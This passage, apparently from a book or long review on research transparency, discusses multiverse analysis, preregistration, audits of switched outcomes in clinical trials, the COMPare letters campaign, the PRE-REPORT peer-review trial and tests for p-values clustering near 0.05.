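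Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad raise a more serious objection to multiverse methods. They argue that most researchers who build a multiverse never justify treating its options as equally good, and that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytic "black hole". Bad options usually widen the spread of results, but they can also make a weak result look solid. In the tutoring example, adding the option to analyze only pupils who kept attending would double the grid from 8 to 16 specifications. If struggling pupils were the ones who quit, the eight new results would make tutoring look better than it is and raise the share of positive and significant results.

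Screening out indefensible analyses helps, but experts disagree about which analyses are defensible. Gao and Xiao's validator rejected 281 of 1,857 options, and in three cases it rejected the published paper's own main choice. The human reviewers in Miao's experiment agreed with one another only a little better than chance, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages from a multiverse analysis therefore depend on who chose the options, and should not be read as the probability that a claim is true.

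### What fixing one path achieves

Suppose two teams plan to analyse the tutoring experiment, and each registers its analysis before seeing any scores. One chooses maths scores for all pupils, adjusted for last year's scores, and finds a gain of 2.1 points (p = 0.04). The other chooses the average of both subjects, with the same pupils and adjustment, and finds a gain of 0.9 points (p = 0.37). Neither team chose its analysis because of the result, so each had a 5% risk of a false positive if tutoring does nothing. A reader who saw only the first team's article could trust its p-value and still not know that an equally reasonable plan produced a much weaker result.

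Preregistration stops researchers from selecting an analysis by its result, but it does not show that another defensible analysis would give the same result. Aczel and colleagues predict, but did not test, that if every study were preregistered, the tendency of published effects to exceed reanalysed ones would shrink or disappear, while the spread among analysts' results would barely change. They also argue that choosing an analysis in advance gives it no special statistical or epistemic status.

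An analysis chosen before seeing the data can still be an arbitrary choice, as when a survey researcher registers one of several equally good measures of support for welfare. The choice is less arbitrary in a drug trial when the sponsor and regulator have agreed on an estimand, the treatment effect the trial is meant to estimate. They then have a reason to prefer the analysis that estimates it, and that reason does not depend on the data.

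Researchers can get both kinds of protection by registering the grid as well as the main analysis. In the tutoring experiment, the plan would list all eight specifications, name the one that decides whether the tutoring worked, and describe the test of the whole curve. The researchers could not then promote whichever result looked best, and readers could see how closely the other seven results agreed with the main one.

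## Audits comparing registered outcomes with published ones

Fixing an outcome in advance protects readers only if the researchers then report that outcome. Auditors check this by comparing the published article with the earlier plan. They have done so for thousands of clinical trials, and a typical audit finds that about a third published a primary outcome that did not match the plan. This proportion varies widely between audits, partly because auditors disagree about what counts as a mismatch and which version of the plan to use.

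### How an audit works

Auditors start with a sample of published articles or registry entries and search for the matching entry or article. They then read the version of each entry that was current when the first participant enrolled. If the investigators registered late, no version can show what they had planned before they had any data.

Next, the auditors list the primary outcomes in the registry entry and in the article, including how and when each was measured. Some articles never name a primary outcome. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, found 48 such articles among 292. For these, they used the outcome on which the investigators had based the sample size or, if there was none, the first one reported. The auditors then compare the two lists and classify each mismatch, usually as an omission,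 a downgrading, an upgrading, a new outcome or a change of timing. Finally, they check whether the article acknowledges the change.

Auditors have to use judgement when they classify discrepancies between registered and published outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits, describes a trial that registered visual acuity at six months as its primary outcome but published the three-year incidence of myopia. The auditors coded this as a change of timing. Another team could have called it a new outcome, because visual acuity is how sharply someone sees, while the article defined myopia by the strength of lens needed to correct it.

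Two people normally classify each trial independently. Statisticians measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Holst and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of 0.81 when comparing versions of a registry entry but only 0.46 when comparing entries with articles. The work is also slow. *COMPare*, a project that checked 67 trials, took one to seven hours on each.

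### Trials before and after the journals' rule

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared published articles with protocols from the files of two Danish ethics committees, because registries hardly existed when the team chose its sample. The sample comprised 102 published randomised trials that the committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 82 of these, the protocol or the article named a primary outcome, and in 51 of the 82 (62%) the two documents disagreed. Trialists had given a planned primary outcome a lower rank or none in 26 trials, omitted one in 20, promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12 and introduced a new primary outcome in 11. No article acknowledged a change.

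These changes favoured significant results in 16 trials, non-significant results in 14 and both in 11, and in the other ten the direction was unclear. This is little evidence that investigators chose their primary outcomes by p-value. But when Chan's team looked at all outcomes, significant efficacy results had 2.4 times the odds of non-significant ones of being reported in enough detail to combine with results from other trials. For harms, the odds ratio was 4.7. The team also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 incorrectly said they had not.

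In 2009, four years after the journals' registration rule took effect, Mathieu and colleagues published an early audit of 323 trials in leading journals. Only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. Of these, 46 (31%) had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes, a figure Prieto and colleagues also report. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction of the discrepancy in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured statistically significant results.

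Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, collected 27 audits. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a discrepancy between their registered and published outcomes, and the middle half of the audits ranged from 17% to 45%. The median was 41% among audits of trials registered before enrolment. This does not mean that early registration encourages switching, because an investigator who registers after seeing the results can copy the article's outcomes into the entry, and the trial will pass the audit.

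The 2023 review included 70 audits of primary outcomes, covering 6,314 studies, and estimated that on average 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy between registered and published outcomes. It estimated that a new audit could find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. For secondary outcomes, the average was 50% to 75%. Only 4% to 19% of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed one. Among discrepancies whose direction auditors had assessed, 49% to 66% favoured statistically significant results. All ranges are 95% intervals.

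Many audits cover one specialty or a few prominent journals, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, drew a random 5% of the trial reports that their search found for 2011 to 2015, in any field. They could audit 389 trials, and 130 of these (33.4%) had changed a primary outcome. The trial investigators had omitted or failed to label a registered outcome in 66 trials, published a new one in 40, changed the timing in 17, downgraded a primary outcome in six and upgraded another outcome to primary in one.

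Chen's sample originally contained 559 trials. The auditors excluded four that were unregistered, 92 that were registered after completion and 74 with a missing or unclear primary outcome. Only 259 of the 559 (46%) had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended and then published the same one.

Trials that changed their primary outcome reported effects 16% larger on average, measured by odds ratios, than trials that did not. When Chen's team excluded trials with more than two groups, the gap shrank to 4%, which could easily be chance. Even a reliable gap would not prove that switching enlarged the effects, since trials that switch may differ in other ways.

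The audits do not support the idea, which Study 329 might suggest, that companies switch outcomes more than universities do. In the 2023 review, industry-funded studies were 9% to 39% less likely to contain a discrepancy. Jones and colleagues found nine audits on the question, of which one favoured industry and eight found no significant difference. Companies may do better because their regulatory staff keep registry entries and articles consistent. Comparing the two would not reveal an outcome that a company measured but listed in neither.

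### Changes within the registry

An audit's result depends on which version of the registry entry the auditor uses. If investigators edit the entry to match their article, a comparison with the latest version will show no discrepancy. Of the 89 audits in the 2023 review, 29 used the original version, 15 used the most recent, and 35 did not report which they used.

Holst and colleagues downloaded the full registry history of 1,746 published randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017. They compared the entries as they stood when the first patient joined, at completion, at publication and at the time of the audit. They counted the four kinds of outcome switching as major changes. Minor changes included moving an assessment from 24 to 48 hours, or adding that relatives would record a patient's seizures.

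Of the registry entries, 23% had a primary outcome changed after the trial started, and 8% had a major change. Holst's team also read the published articles for 292 randomly chosen trials.

| Where the primary outcome changed | Any change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Between the latest entry and the article | 120 (41%) | 54 (18%) |
| Only between versions of the entry | 41 (14%) | 13 (4%) |
| Either | 161 (55%) | 67 (23%) |

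An auditor who looked only at the latest registry entry would have missed 41 of the 161 trials with a change, about a quarter. Only two of the 161 articles mentioned a change. In one, the investigators explained that their new outcome was a "more sensitive and direct measurement", and in the other, they promised a separate article on the missing outcomes.

Of the full set of 1,746 trials, 49 had a major change between completion and publication, and another 36 had one after publication. An edit after publication cannot have influenced the article, but it can hide a mismatch from anyone who checks later. Holst's team did not know when the investigators had closed each dataset, so they could not tell which edits came after someone had seen the results.

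Other studies of registry histories found the same thing. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* counted 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry entries of 122 trials, compared with nine between the last entry and the article. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 of 54 trials (48%) had added, removed, reranked or substantially redefined a primary outcome. Nearly all the trials with changes recorded them after completion or publication, and about 90% did not disclose them.

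Many of these edits are harmless. In 61% of the sleep trials, the investigators had made an outcome clearer or more specific. All 54 trials had posted results, and sponsors may well tidy their entries when they do that. But an edit that adds detail after the results are in is hard to interpret, because the investigators could have chosen among several definitions.

Software could reduce the work these checks take. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* validated a method based on OpenAI's GPT models against human comparisons of the original and latest registry entries for 150 trials. Of the 1,032 outcomes in the original entries, 19.7% were missing from the latest ones. Of the 1,260 outcomes in the latest entries, 34.2% were new and 10.6% were unchanged.

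### Cohort studies

In a cohort study, researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, but doctors and patients decide who gets it. The journals' rule does not cover such studies, so registering them is voluntary. Nobody is blinded, and the data may exist in hospital records before the researchers write a plan.

Outcome switching can also do more damage in a cohort study than in a randomised trial. If a treatment does nothing, significant differences in a randomised trial arise mainly by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as trials get larger. In a cohort study, the patients who chose surgery may have been younger and fitter from the start, so surgery may appear to improve several outcomes it does not affect. A researcher looking for a significant outcome will find these false effects, and a larger sample makes them more statistically significant.

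In *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Song, Jespersen and colleagues audited cohort studies that compared treated and untreated groups. They screened 9,965 registry records and found 124 studies that had registered within a month of starting, between 2014 and 2016, and had published results by 2024. Of these, 60 (48%) had switched a primary outcome, and only two of the 60 explained why. Omission and downgrading each occurred in 32 studies, a new outcome in 25 and upgrading in two. In an earlier count that the team presented at the Peer Review Congress, the rate was 47% of 127 studies.

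In 57 studies, the researchers had switched outcomes in some way other than simply omitting one. Song's team counted a switch as favouring significance if it introduced or promoted a significant outcome, or downgraded a non-significant one. By that test, the switches in 44 of the 57 studies (77%) favoured significance.

By a rough calculation, about half of the switches in these studies would favour significance even if researchers had switched without regard to results. If 70% of all outcomes were significant, a new or promoted outcome would favour significance 70% of the time and a downgraded one 30% of the time. With 27 new or promoted outcomes and 32 downgraded ones, the overall rate would be (27 × 0.7 + 32 × 0.3) / 59 = 48%. If only 30% of outcomes were significant, it would be 52%. The observed 77% is therefore hard to attribute to chance, though some of the excess could have an innocent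 cause. Researchers may downgrade an outcome because too few patients had the event, and an outcome with few events is also unlikely to be significant.

The 48% may understate the problem among cohort studies generally, since researchers who register voluntarily and on time are probably more careful than most. Even so, only 30 of the 124 entries specified all four elements that Song's team looked for: the measurement, how it was expressed for each patient (such as change from the start), the summary for each group and the time point.

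*An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* examined another non-randomised design, the interrupted time series, in which researchers compare the trend in an outcome before and after a change such as a new policy. Of 572 outcomes, 117 appeared only in the protocol and 56 only in the report of results.

### Whether trials follow their analysis plans

Researchers can report the registered outcome but change how they analyse it. Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, looked for such changes in 101 randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in early 2018. For 89 of the trials, they found a protocol or statistical analysis plan that covered the main analysis, and they compared the earliest available version with the article on four points.

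Cro's team counted two kinds of discrepancy. A "change" means the investigators departed from their plan, for example by adjusting for age when the plan specified no adjustment. An "addition" means the plan left the choice open, for example by promising to adjust for "important" characteristics without naming them. The table shows the discrepancies that neither the article nor a later version of the plan explained.

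| Part of the analysis | Trials affected (of 89) | Changes | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 31 (35%) | 15 | 17 |
| Patients included | 28 (31%) | 12 | 16 |
| Covariates | 23 (26%) | 16 | 7 |
| Missing data | 16 (18%) | 3 | 13 |

Of the 89 trials, 54 (61%) had at least one unexplained discrepancy between the planned and published analyses, 22 had none, and 13 were reported too poorly to tell. Of the 99 discrepancies, 53 were additions, meaning analysis details that the plan had not specified. Preventing these would have required more detailed plans rather than stricter enforcement, because the investigators had not broken any commitment.

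In 17 of the 22 trials, the investigators had departed from the original plan but explained the change. Cro's team accepted a later version of the plan as an explanation even if it gave no reason. Across the whole sample, only two articles explained a discrepancy to the reader.

Separate analysis plans seem to help. Of the 46 trials with one, 48% had an unexplained discrepancy, against 74% of the 43 with only a protocol. But some of that gap comes from the method, which counted any change written into an analysis plan as explained. Many plans were also late. Nine of the 46 were dated before recruitment began, 13 were dated after it ended, and 11 had no date. E9 allows a late plan if the statisticians are still blinded, but only 11 of the 101 trials stated that the statistician remained blinded until the plan was signed.

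Making the plan public early did not prevent unexplained discrepancies, which occurred in 74% of trials whose plan was available before the results and 47% of trials whose plan was released with the article. Early plans probably had more time to go out of date, while a plan released with the article may be a revised version that already matches it.

Chan and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2008 for 70 of the Danish trials from the 1990s. According to Cro's team, Chan's group found unexplained discrepancies in 60% of trials for the statistical model, 44% for the patients included, 82% for covariates and 80% for the handling of missing data. Planning may have improved since then, but Cro's team had access to separate analysis plans and sampled only leading journals, and both would lower its count of discrepancies. Rates vary greatly between audits of analyses, and *Evidence for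 the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (2014), a review of such audits, gives a range from 3 of 42 trials to 7 of 8.

### Motives and missing outcomes

Audits can show that an outcome changed but rarely why. Some changes have good practical reasons. Chan and colleagues suspected that some investigators did not know a "primary" outcome should be chosen in advance and had applied the term to whichever result seemed most important. When they asked why efficacy outcomes had gone unreported, investigators for 23 trials gave reasons, with seven citing the lack of a significant result, seven a lack of space and seven a lack of clinical importance. Leaving out an outcome because its result was not significant is selective reporting, although the investigators who gave this reason may not have seen it that way.

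Auditors also cannot detect the switching of outcomes that no document lists. The protocols and articles in Chan's sample listed a median of 27 outcomes per trial, while Forbes's sleep trials had registered a median of four. These are different kinds of trial, but the gap suggests that a registry entry often covers only part of what investigators measure.

Vague registry entries also hide changes. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (2018) found that the published primary outcome differed from the original entry in 26% of 413 trials, and that the registered outcome was too vague to compare in another 13%. The number of switches detected can therefore rise when investigators write more precise entries.

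### Whether switching has become less common

The clearest sign of a decline is the difference between the oldest audit and a later one. Chan's team found major discrepancies in 62% of trials approved in the mid-1990s, while Holst's team found major changes in 23% of trials completed between 2009 and 2017. The two audits used similar definitions, but Chan's team worked from full protocols, which contain more outcomes that investigators can drop or promote. Most other audits found rates between 23% and 62%.

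| Audit | Studies | Plan compared | Primary outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 82 trials approved 1994–95 | Latest protocol | 62% |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 147 trials published in 2008 | Registry entry | 31% |
| Chen and colleagues | 389 trials published 2011–15 | Original entry | 33% |
| Holst and colleagues | 292 trials completed 2009–17 | All versions of the entry | 55% (major: 23%) |
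| Forbes and colleagues | 54 sleep trials registered 2017–24 | First entry against latest entry | 48% |

The rates in the table do not establish a trend, because each team defined a change differently. Excluding minor changes lowers Holst's figure from 55% to 23%, a larger drop than most of the differences between audits.

Comparisons within a single study avoid that problem. Chen's team found no difference by year. Among the 338 trials for which they could calculate an effect, the share with a changed primary outcome stayed between 26% and 33% from 2011 to 2015. The 2023 review found no relation between an audit's year of publication and the rate it reported (p = 0.83), though it only covered audits up to 2019.

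Holst's team found that the odds of a change within the registry entry fell by 26% for each later year of registration. This may reflect better practice, but every trial in the sample had finished by 2017, so there was less time to change the entries of trials registered later. The team found no such decline in mismatches between the latest entry and the published article.

Although trials of COVID-19 treatments began long after registration became routine, *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found switched primary outcomes in 104 of 212 (49%). The investigators justified the switch in 16 of the 104 reports, a small share but higher than the 2 of 161 that Holst's team found. In a smaller sample, *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* reports that 8 of 19 changes to registered primary outcomes came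 with a justification. Investigators may have become more willing to explain changes, or the pandemic may have made changes easier to justify.

These audits cannot show how often investigators would have switched outcomes without registration. An unregistered trial has no public plan to check its article against, so the audits leave out the trials that would serve as a comparison group. Auditors with access to ethics committee files could compare protocols with articles for both registered and unregistered trials, but any difference between the groups might arise because investigators who chose to register were already less likely to switch.

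## Attempts to make journals enforce registered outcomes

In late 2015, the COMPare project at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine tried to get articles with switched outcomes corrected as they came out. Most audits of outcome switching are published years after the articles they check, when a correction would reach few readers. COMPare covered every trial published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November. All five were publicly listed as endorsing the CONSORT checklist, which asks authors to declare changes to their outcomes.

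### What COMPare counted

At least three people checked each trial. They took the planned outcomes from a public protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, from the registry entry as it stood then. Only 29 of the 67 trials had such a protocol. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared the change.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
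|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The trialists correctly reported 74 of 97 planned primary outcomes and 450 of 818 planned secondary outcomes. They declared only 14% of the outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared.

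The figures for single journals rest on few trials, and the count of new outcomes depends on the team's strict rule of treating each time point as a separate outcome. One trial in *The BMJ* had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years without registering the time points, and it accounts for 21 of that journal's 25 undeclared outcomes. The trial's investigators complained that this exaggerated the amount of switching. The rule is meant to catch authors who report only the best time points, but here it counted repeated measurements on the same questionnaires as separate new outcomes.

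The team found at least one discrepancy in 58 trials (87%). This is far above the roughly one-third reported in other audits because it includes secondary and added outcomes. Thirteen trials (19%) did not report a planned primary outcome. The team compared that with the median of 31% in earlier audits and concluded that its method was, if anything, lenient. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the earlier audits also counted new primary outcomes.

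The team also changed its own outcomes. Its protocol listed four primary outcomes: the share of planned outcomes reported, the share of reported outcomes that were undeclared additions, the share of letters published and the delay before publication. At the end it added the number of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, to allow comparison with earlier audits, and the number with a public protocol, because some editors had said that protocols were more reliable than registries. The team had asked trialists only to declare and explain such changes, and the article does so for both additions.

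### Fifty-eight letters

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, keeping to the journals' deadlines and word limits. The letters listed or counted the discrepancies and did not comment on motives. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%), after a median delay of 99 days.

*The Lancet* printed most of the letters it got from the COMPare team, on average 150 days after they were sent, usually with a reply from the trialists. Its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been reported correctly, even when the team asked. *The BMJ* posted both of its letters online and issued a formal correction to one trial, but not to another with similar faults. *Annals* posted all five of its letters online and printed two. Its editors added a comment under four of the five cautioning readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. After that, no trialists replied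 about their outcomes. The editors later said they had not meant to discourage replies.

*JAMA*'s editors objected that the letters were repetitive and too vague about which outcomes were wrong. The team cut the repetition and named every misreported outcome in its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either.

### Objections and replies

Editors at *Annals* defended changes of plan, writing that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". The team agreed that investigators may change their outcomes, and asked only that they report the change in the article.

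The investigators of PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, made a better version of this argument in *The Lancet*. They replied that they had followed a signed analysis plan completed before anyone unblinded the data. If so, they cannot have chosen their outcomes based on the results, which is what E9 is meant to prevent. But under CONSORT, authors should declare every change made since the trial began, including blind changes, because readers cannot otherwise distinguish these from changes made after seeing the results. According to the team, the outcomes registered in February and July 2015 also differed from each other and from those in the trial's June 2015 protocol.

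Other editors appealed to clinical judgement. Dan Longo, a deputy editor of NEJM, wrote in emails published by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that reviewers and editors decided case by case which data to include. *Annals* likewise said it had found nothing that would change the interpretation of one trial. Goldacre's team accepted that many switches leave a trial's conclusion intact, but argued that tolerating them helps authors who do mean to mislead escape notice. Another problem with relying on judgement is that editors and reviewers have already seen the results when they decide what belongs in an article.

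The editors also distrusted the registries. *Annals* called early entries vague and outdated and said that it relied on protocols. *JAMA* said that inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. Other audits have found that entries are often vague, but trialists write them. The team answered that it had used registry entries only where no earlier protocol was public, which was the case for all five *Annals* trials. One of these trials had been published with an offer to share its protocol on request, but when the team asked, the drug company Gilead refused and called it confidential. *Annals* corrected the article's data-sharing statement, and in April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, which its editors said they had already planned to do.

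*NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every outcome. The team replied that the average trial report included 5.4 new outcomes, which also took up space. This reply is weaker for *NEJM*, where trial reports omitted 214 planned secondary outcomes and added only 63 undeclared ones, so dropping the additions would not have made enough room. A stronger reply is that online appendices have no such limit, and the team counted outcomes reported there. Longo also argued that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and registry entry, but that check had taken the team up to seven hours for a single trial.

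A few disputes were about facts. NEJM gave journalists a list of nine supposed errors in the team's assessments of two trials, and the team rejected all nine. In one case, the editors said that a hepatitis C trial had reported a patient's response "at week 4", but the article gave results for the fourth week of treatment, while the registered outcome was for the fourth week after treatment ended. Another case is harder to judge. The registry entry gave a time point of "up to 8 weeks", the article reported weeks 2 and 4, and the team counted the outcome as missing. No independent referee settled these disputes. The team admitted two coding errors among 756 discrepancies, both after feedback from trialists.

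A companion paper to *COMPare* covers the replies that 20 groups of trialists made to the 23 published letters. Eight groups acknowledged a specific discrepancy. One said that word limits had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, though its article reported 16 unplanned outcomes. Three said that their mistake was not updating the registry entry, but updating it would only have hidden the mismatch.

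Because the letters were part of an organised campaign, editors may have treated them differently from ordinary correspondence. The project also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the campaign made later articles more accurate.

### PRE-REPORT

Letters to a journal can point out a switched outcome only after the article is published. Peer reviewers could catch the switch earlier, but most do not look for one. In *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013) surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial and found that only a third had examined its registry entry. Most of the others said that the entry was difficult or inconvenient to find. Of the reviewers who found discrepancies, 89% mentioned them in their comments and 20% advised against accepting the manuscript. These results suggested an easy remedy: sending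 every reviewer the registered outcomes.

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested giving peer reviewers registry information in PRE-REPORT, a randomised trial with 13 medical journals. The journals could not easily give the information to some reviewers and withhold it from others, so the team used a stepped-wedge design. All 13 journals began as controls, with their usual peer review, then switched to the new procedure one after another, in random order, between the third month and the end of the tenth, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The effect of providing peer reviewers with registry information* (2018). This design allows each journal to be compared with itself, and because the journals switched at different times, a general improvement over the year should not be mistaken for an effect of the procedure.

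After a journal switched procedures, its reviewers received a data sheet stating whether and when the trial was registered, when enrolment began, and what the registered primary outcomes were at that point. The editors could also see the sheet. Nobody told the reviewers that a study was under way. Two assessors, who did not know which procedure a manuscript had gone through, later compared each published article with its registry entry.

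| | Without the sheet | With the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts reviewed | 243 | 176 |
| Articles published | 105 | 68 |
| Published primary outcomes matched the registry | 40 (38%) | 27 (40%) |

The simple difference is two percentage points in favour of the sheet, but it mixes journals and months. The team therefore used a statistical model, which estimated the effect at six points against the sheet, with a 90% confidence interval from 27 points worse to 15 points better. The trial gives no sign that the sheet helped and makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it cannot rule out a rise from 38% to 48%, which would easily justify sending an email.

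*Peer reviewed evaluation of registered end-points of randomised trials (the PRE-REPORT study)* (2019), the study's protocol, specified a logistic model, but the team's article reports a linear one. The change matters little here, since the team had no incentive to switch models to get a null result for its own intervention.

The trial's definition of a match left little room for improvement. Any trial registered late or not at all counted as a mismatch, which reviewers could not fix. Jones and colleagues reported at the Peer Review Congress that 56 of the 173 published trials fell into this group. Another 67 matched, so reviewers could have made a difference to only the remaining 50, some of which had registered outcomes too vague to match anything. Editors could have rejected the trials registered late, as the journals' 2005 rule implies, but they accepted 36% of them, compared with 47%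 of those registered on time.

If a reviewer noticed a switch and persuaded the authors to admit it, the article would be better but would still count as a mismatch on the main measure. The team listed disclosure of switches as a secondary outcome. Reviewers could also ignore the sheet, editors could ignore the reviewers, and nobody had to check the final version.

*The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 article, warns that journals willing to join such trials may not be typical, so the results may not apply to other journals. But if the 13 journals cared more about reporting than most, the sheet's failure there would suggest that it would probably fail at other journals too.

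### Reminders and dedicated checkers

A direct request to reviewers did no better than the data sheet. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which journals emailed some reviewers the ten most important and poorly reported checklist items and asked them to make sure that authors covered each one.

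| Articles | Published articles | Items adequately reported, with reminder | Without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results, seven journals | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols, *BMJ Open* | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

These trials measured how completely authors described their methods and results, not whether the outcomes matched a registry. But their intervals are much narrower than PRE-REPORT's and exclude a gain of ten points. Speich's team suggests that unpaid reviewers are too busy for extra tasks and may know the checklists no better than authors do. Reviewers may also have pointed out missing items that authors then didn't add.

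Speich and colleagues cite two earlier randomised trials in which a journal added an expert to check manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Reporting became much more complete in both, although one covered only 24 manuscripts. The journal *Trials* now uses such experts.

In *Discrepancy review* (2022), members of the TARG Meta-Research Group acted as additional reviewers for 21 manuscripts at two journals, one on tobacco research and one on personality psychology. They compared each manuscript with its registration and sent the editor recommendations, usually to disclose or explain a difference. Journals later published 12 of the manuscripts. The group had made 59 comments on these 12, and the manuscripts' authors fully addressed 31, partly addressed ten and ignored 17. Three manuscripts accounted for 13 of the ignored comments.

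The group began with a checklist of 18 features, which took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial. It then switched to eight guiding questions, which took 28 minutes, though that figure comes from only eight reviews. Checkers inside a journal can work faster than COMPare did because they can ask the authors about anything doubtful instead of having to prove it first. The checkers agreed with each other fairly well on the major discrepancies, but hardly better than chance on how important it was to address the discrepancies in a submitted manuscript.

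This feasibility study had no control group, so it shows that authors will often act on such comments but not how many switches the checks prevent. Only two of the published articles were the main report of a clinical trial. Both had an undisclosed change to a secondary outcome, but neither had one to a primary outcome. Of the 18 journals the group approached, five agreed to take part and two sent manuscripts.

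Software might make the checking cheaper still, but the test of the GPT-based method measured its accuracy, not its effect on what journals publish.

*Discrepancy review* outlines a full trial that would randomise individual manuscripts within each journal, avoiding PRE-REPORT's comparisons across months. The trial would need about 49 published manuscripts per arm if dedicated checkers cut the share with a switched primary outcome from 33% to 10%, which is the researchers' best guess. If the share fell only to 23%, the trial would need more than 300 per arm.

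## Whether reported results changed when plans were registered

Audits cannot cover research that had no plan, but researchers can compare the results of hundreds of registered and unregistered studies. If registration stops researchers from choosing favourable outcomes and analyses, registered studies should report fewer significant results, smaller effects, or fewer results that only just reach significance, and researchers have looked for all three.

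### Traces around the threshold

Under the usual 0.05 threshold, a p-value of 0.049 counts as a success and 0.051 as a failure, although the evidence is almost the same. A researcher whose first analysis gives 0.06 therefore has a reason to try another. If many do so, there should be unusually few p-values just above 0.05 and unusually many just below it.

Analysts look for this pattern by converting each p-value into a z-score, which is roughly the number of standard errors between the result and no effect:

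z = −Φ⁻¹(p / 2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values become larger z-scores. In Study 329, the p-value of 0.13 for the total Hamilton score becomes 1.51. A sudden jump around p = 0.05 is easier to see in z-scores because their distribution is closer to a straight line there, while the distribution of p-values curves steeply.

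Real effects and sample sizes vary for reasons unrelated to 1.96, so the distribution of honestly reported test statistics should be smooth there. A density discontinuity test estimates the height of the distribution just below and just above 1.96 and checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain.

The caliper test is simpler and counts the results in a narrow window on each side of the threshold. Suppose 100 results have z-scores between 1.76 and 2.16, which correspond to p-values between about 0.08 and 0.03. Without any selection, about 50 should fall on each side of 1.96. If 63 are above it and 37 below, chance alone would produce an excess that large in fewer than one sample in 100. Perhaps 13 researchers found an analysis that moved their result from below 1.96 to above it. Or perhaps there were once 63 results on each side, and researchers never reported 26 of those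 below 1.96. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

With wide windows, the two sides can also differ without any manipulation because the curve may slope. Rounding can create false spikes too. In a set of trials by Colgate-Palmolive, 137 of 150 p-values were exactly 0.05, so Decker and Ottaviani excluded them as a probable reporting mistake.

Both tests also miss selection that moves a result well past the threshold. In Study 329, the stricter definition of response raised the z-score from 1.60 to 2.33, and both values fall outside the window from 1.76 to 2.16. Gelman (2014) made the related objection that focusing on the spike at 1.96 is misplaced, because forking paths would cause the same problem without a spike.

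### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) and each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published in 2000 or later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

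Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the drop.

| Rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later trials used tougher comparisons than a placebo | 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo |
| Drug companies became less involved | 23 of the 25 later trials had company funding or free drugs |
| Researchers began to publish more of their null results | Nearly all trials of this size reach publication (97% in an earlier NHLBI count) |
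| Later trials were worse at detecting benefits | Their estimates varied less |
| Drug developers ran out of good ideas | Nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier research had supported |

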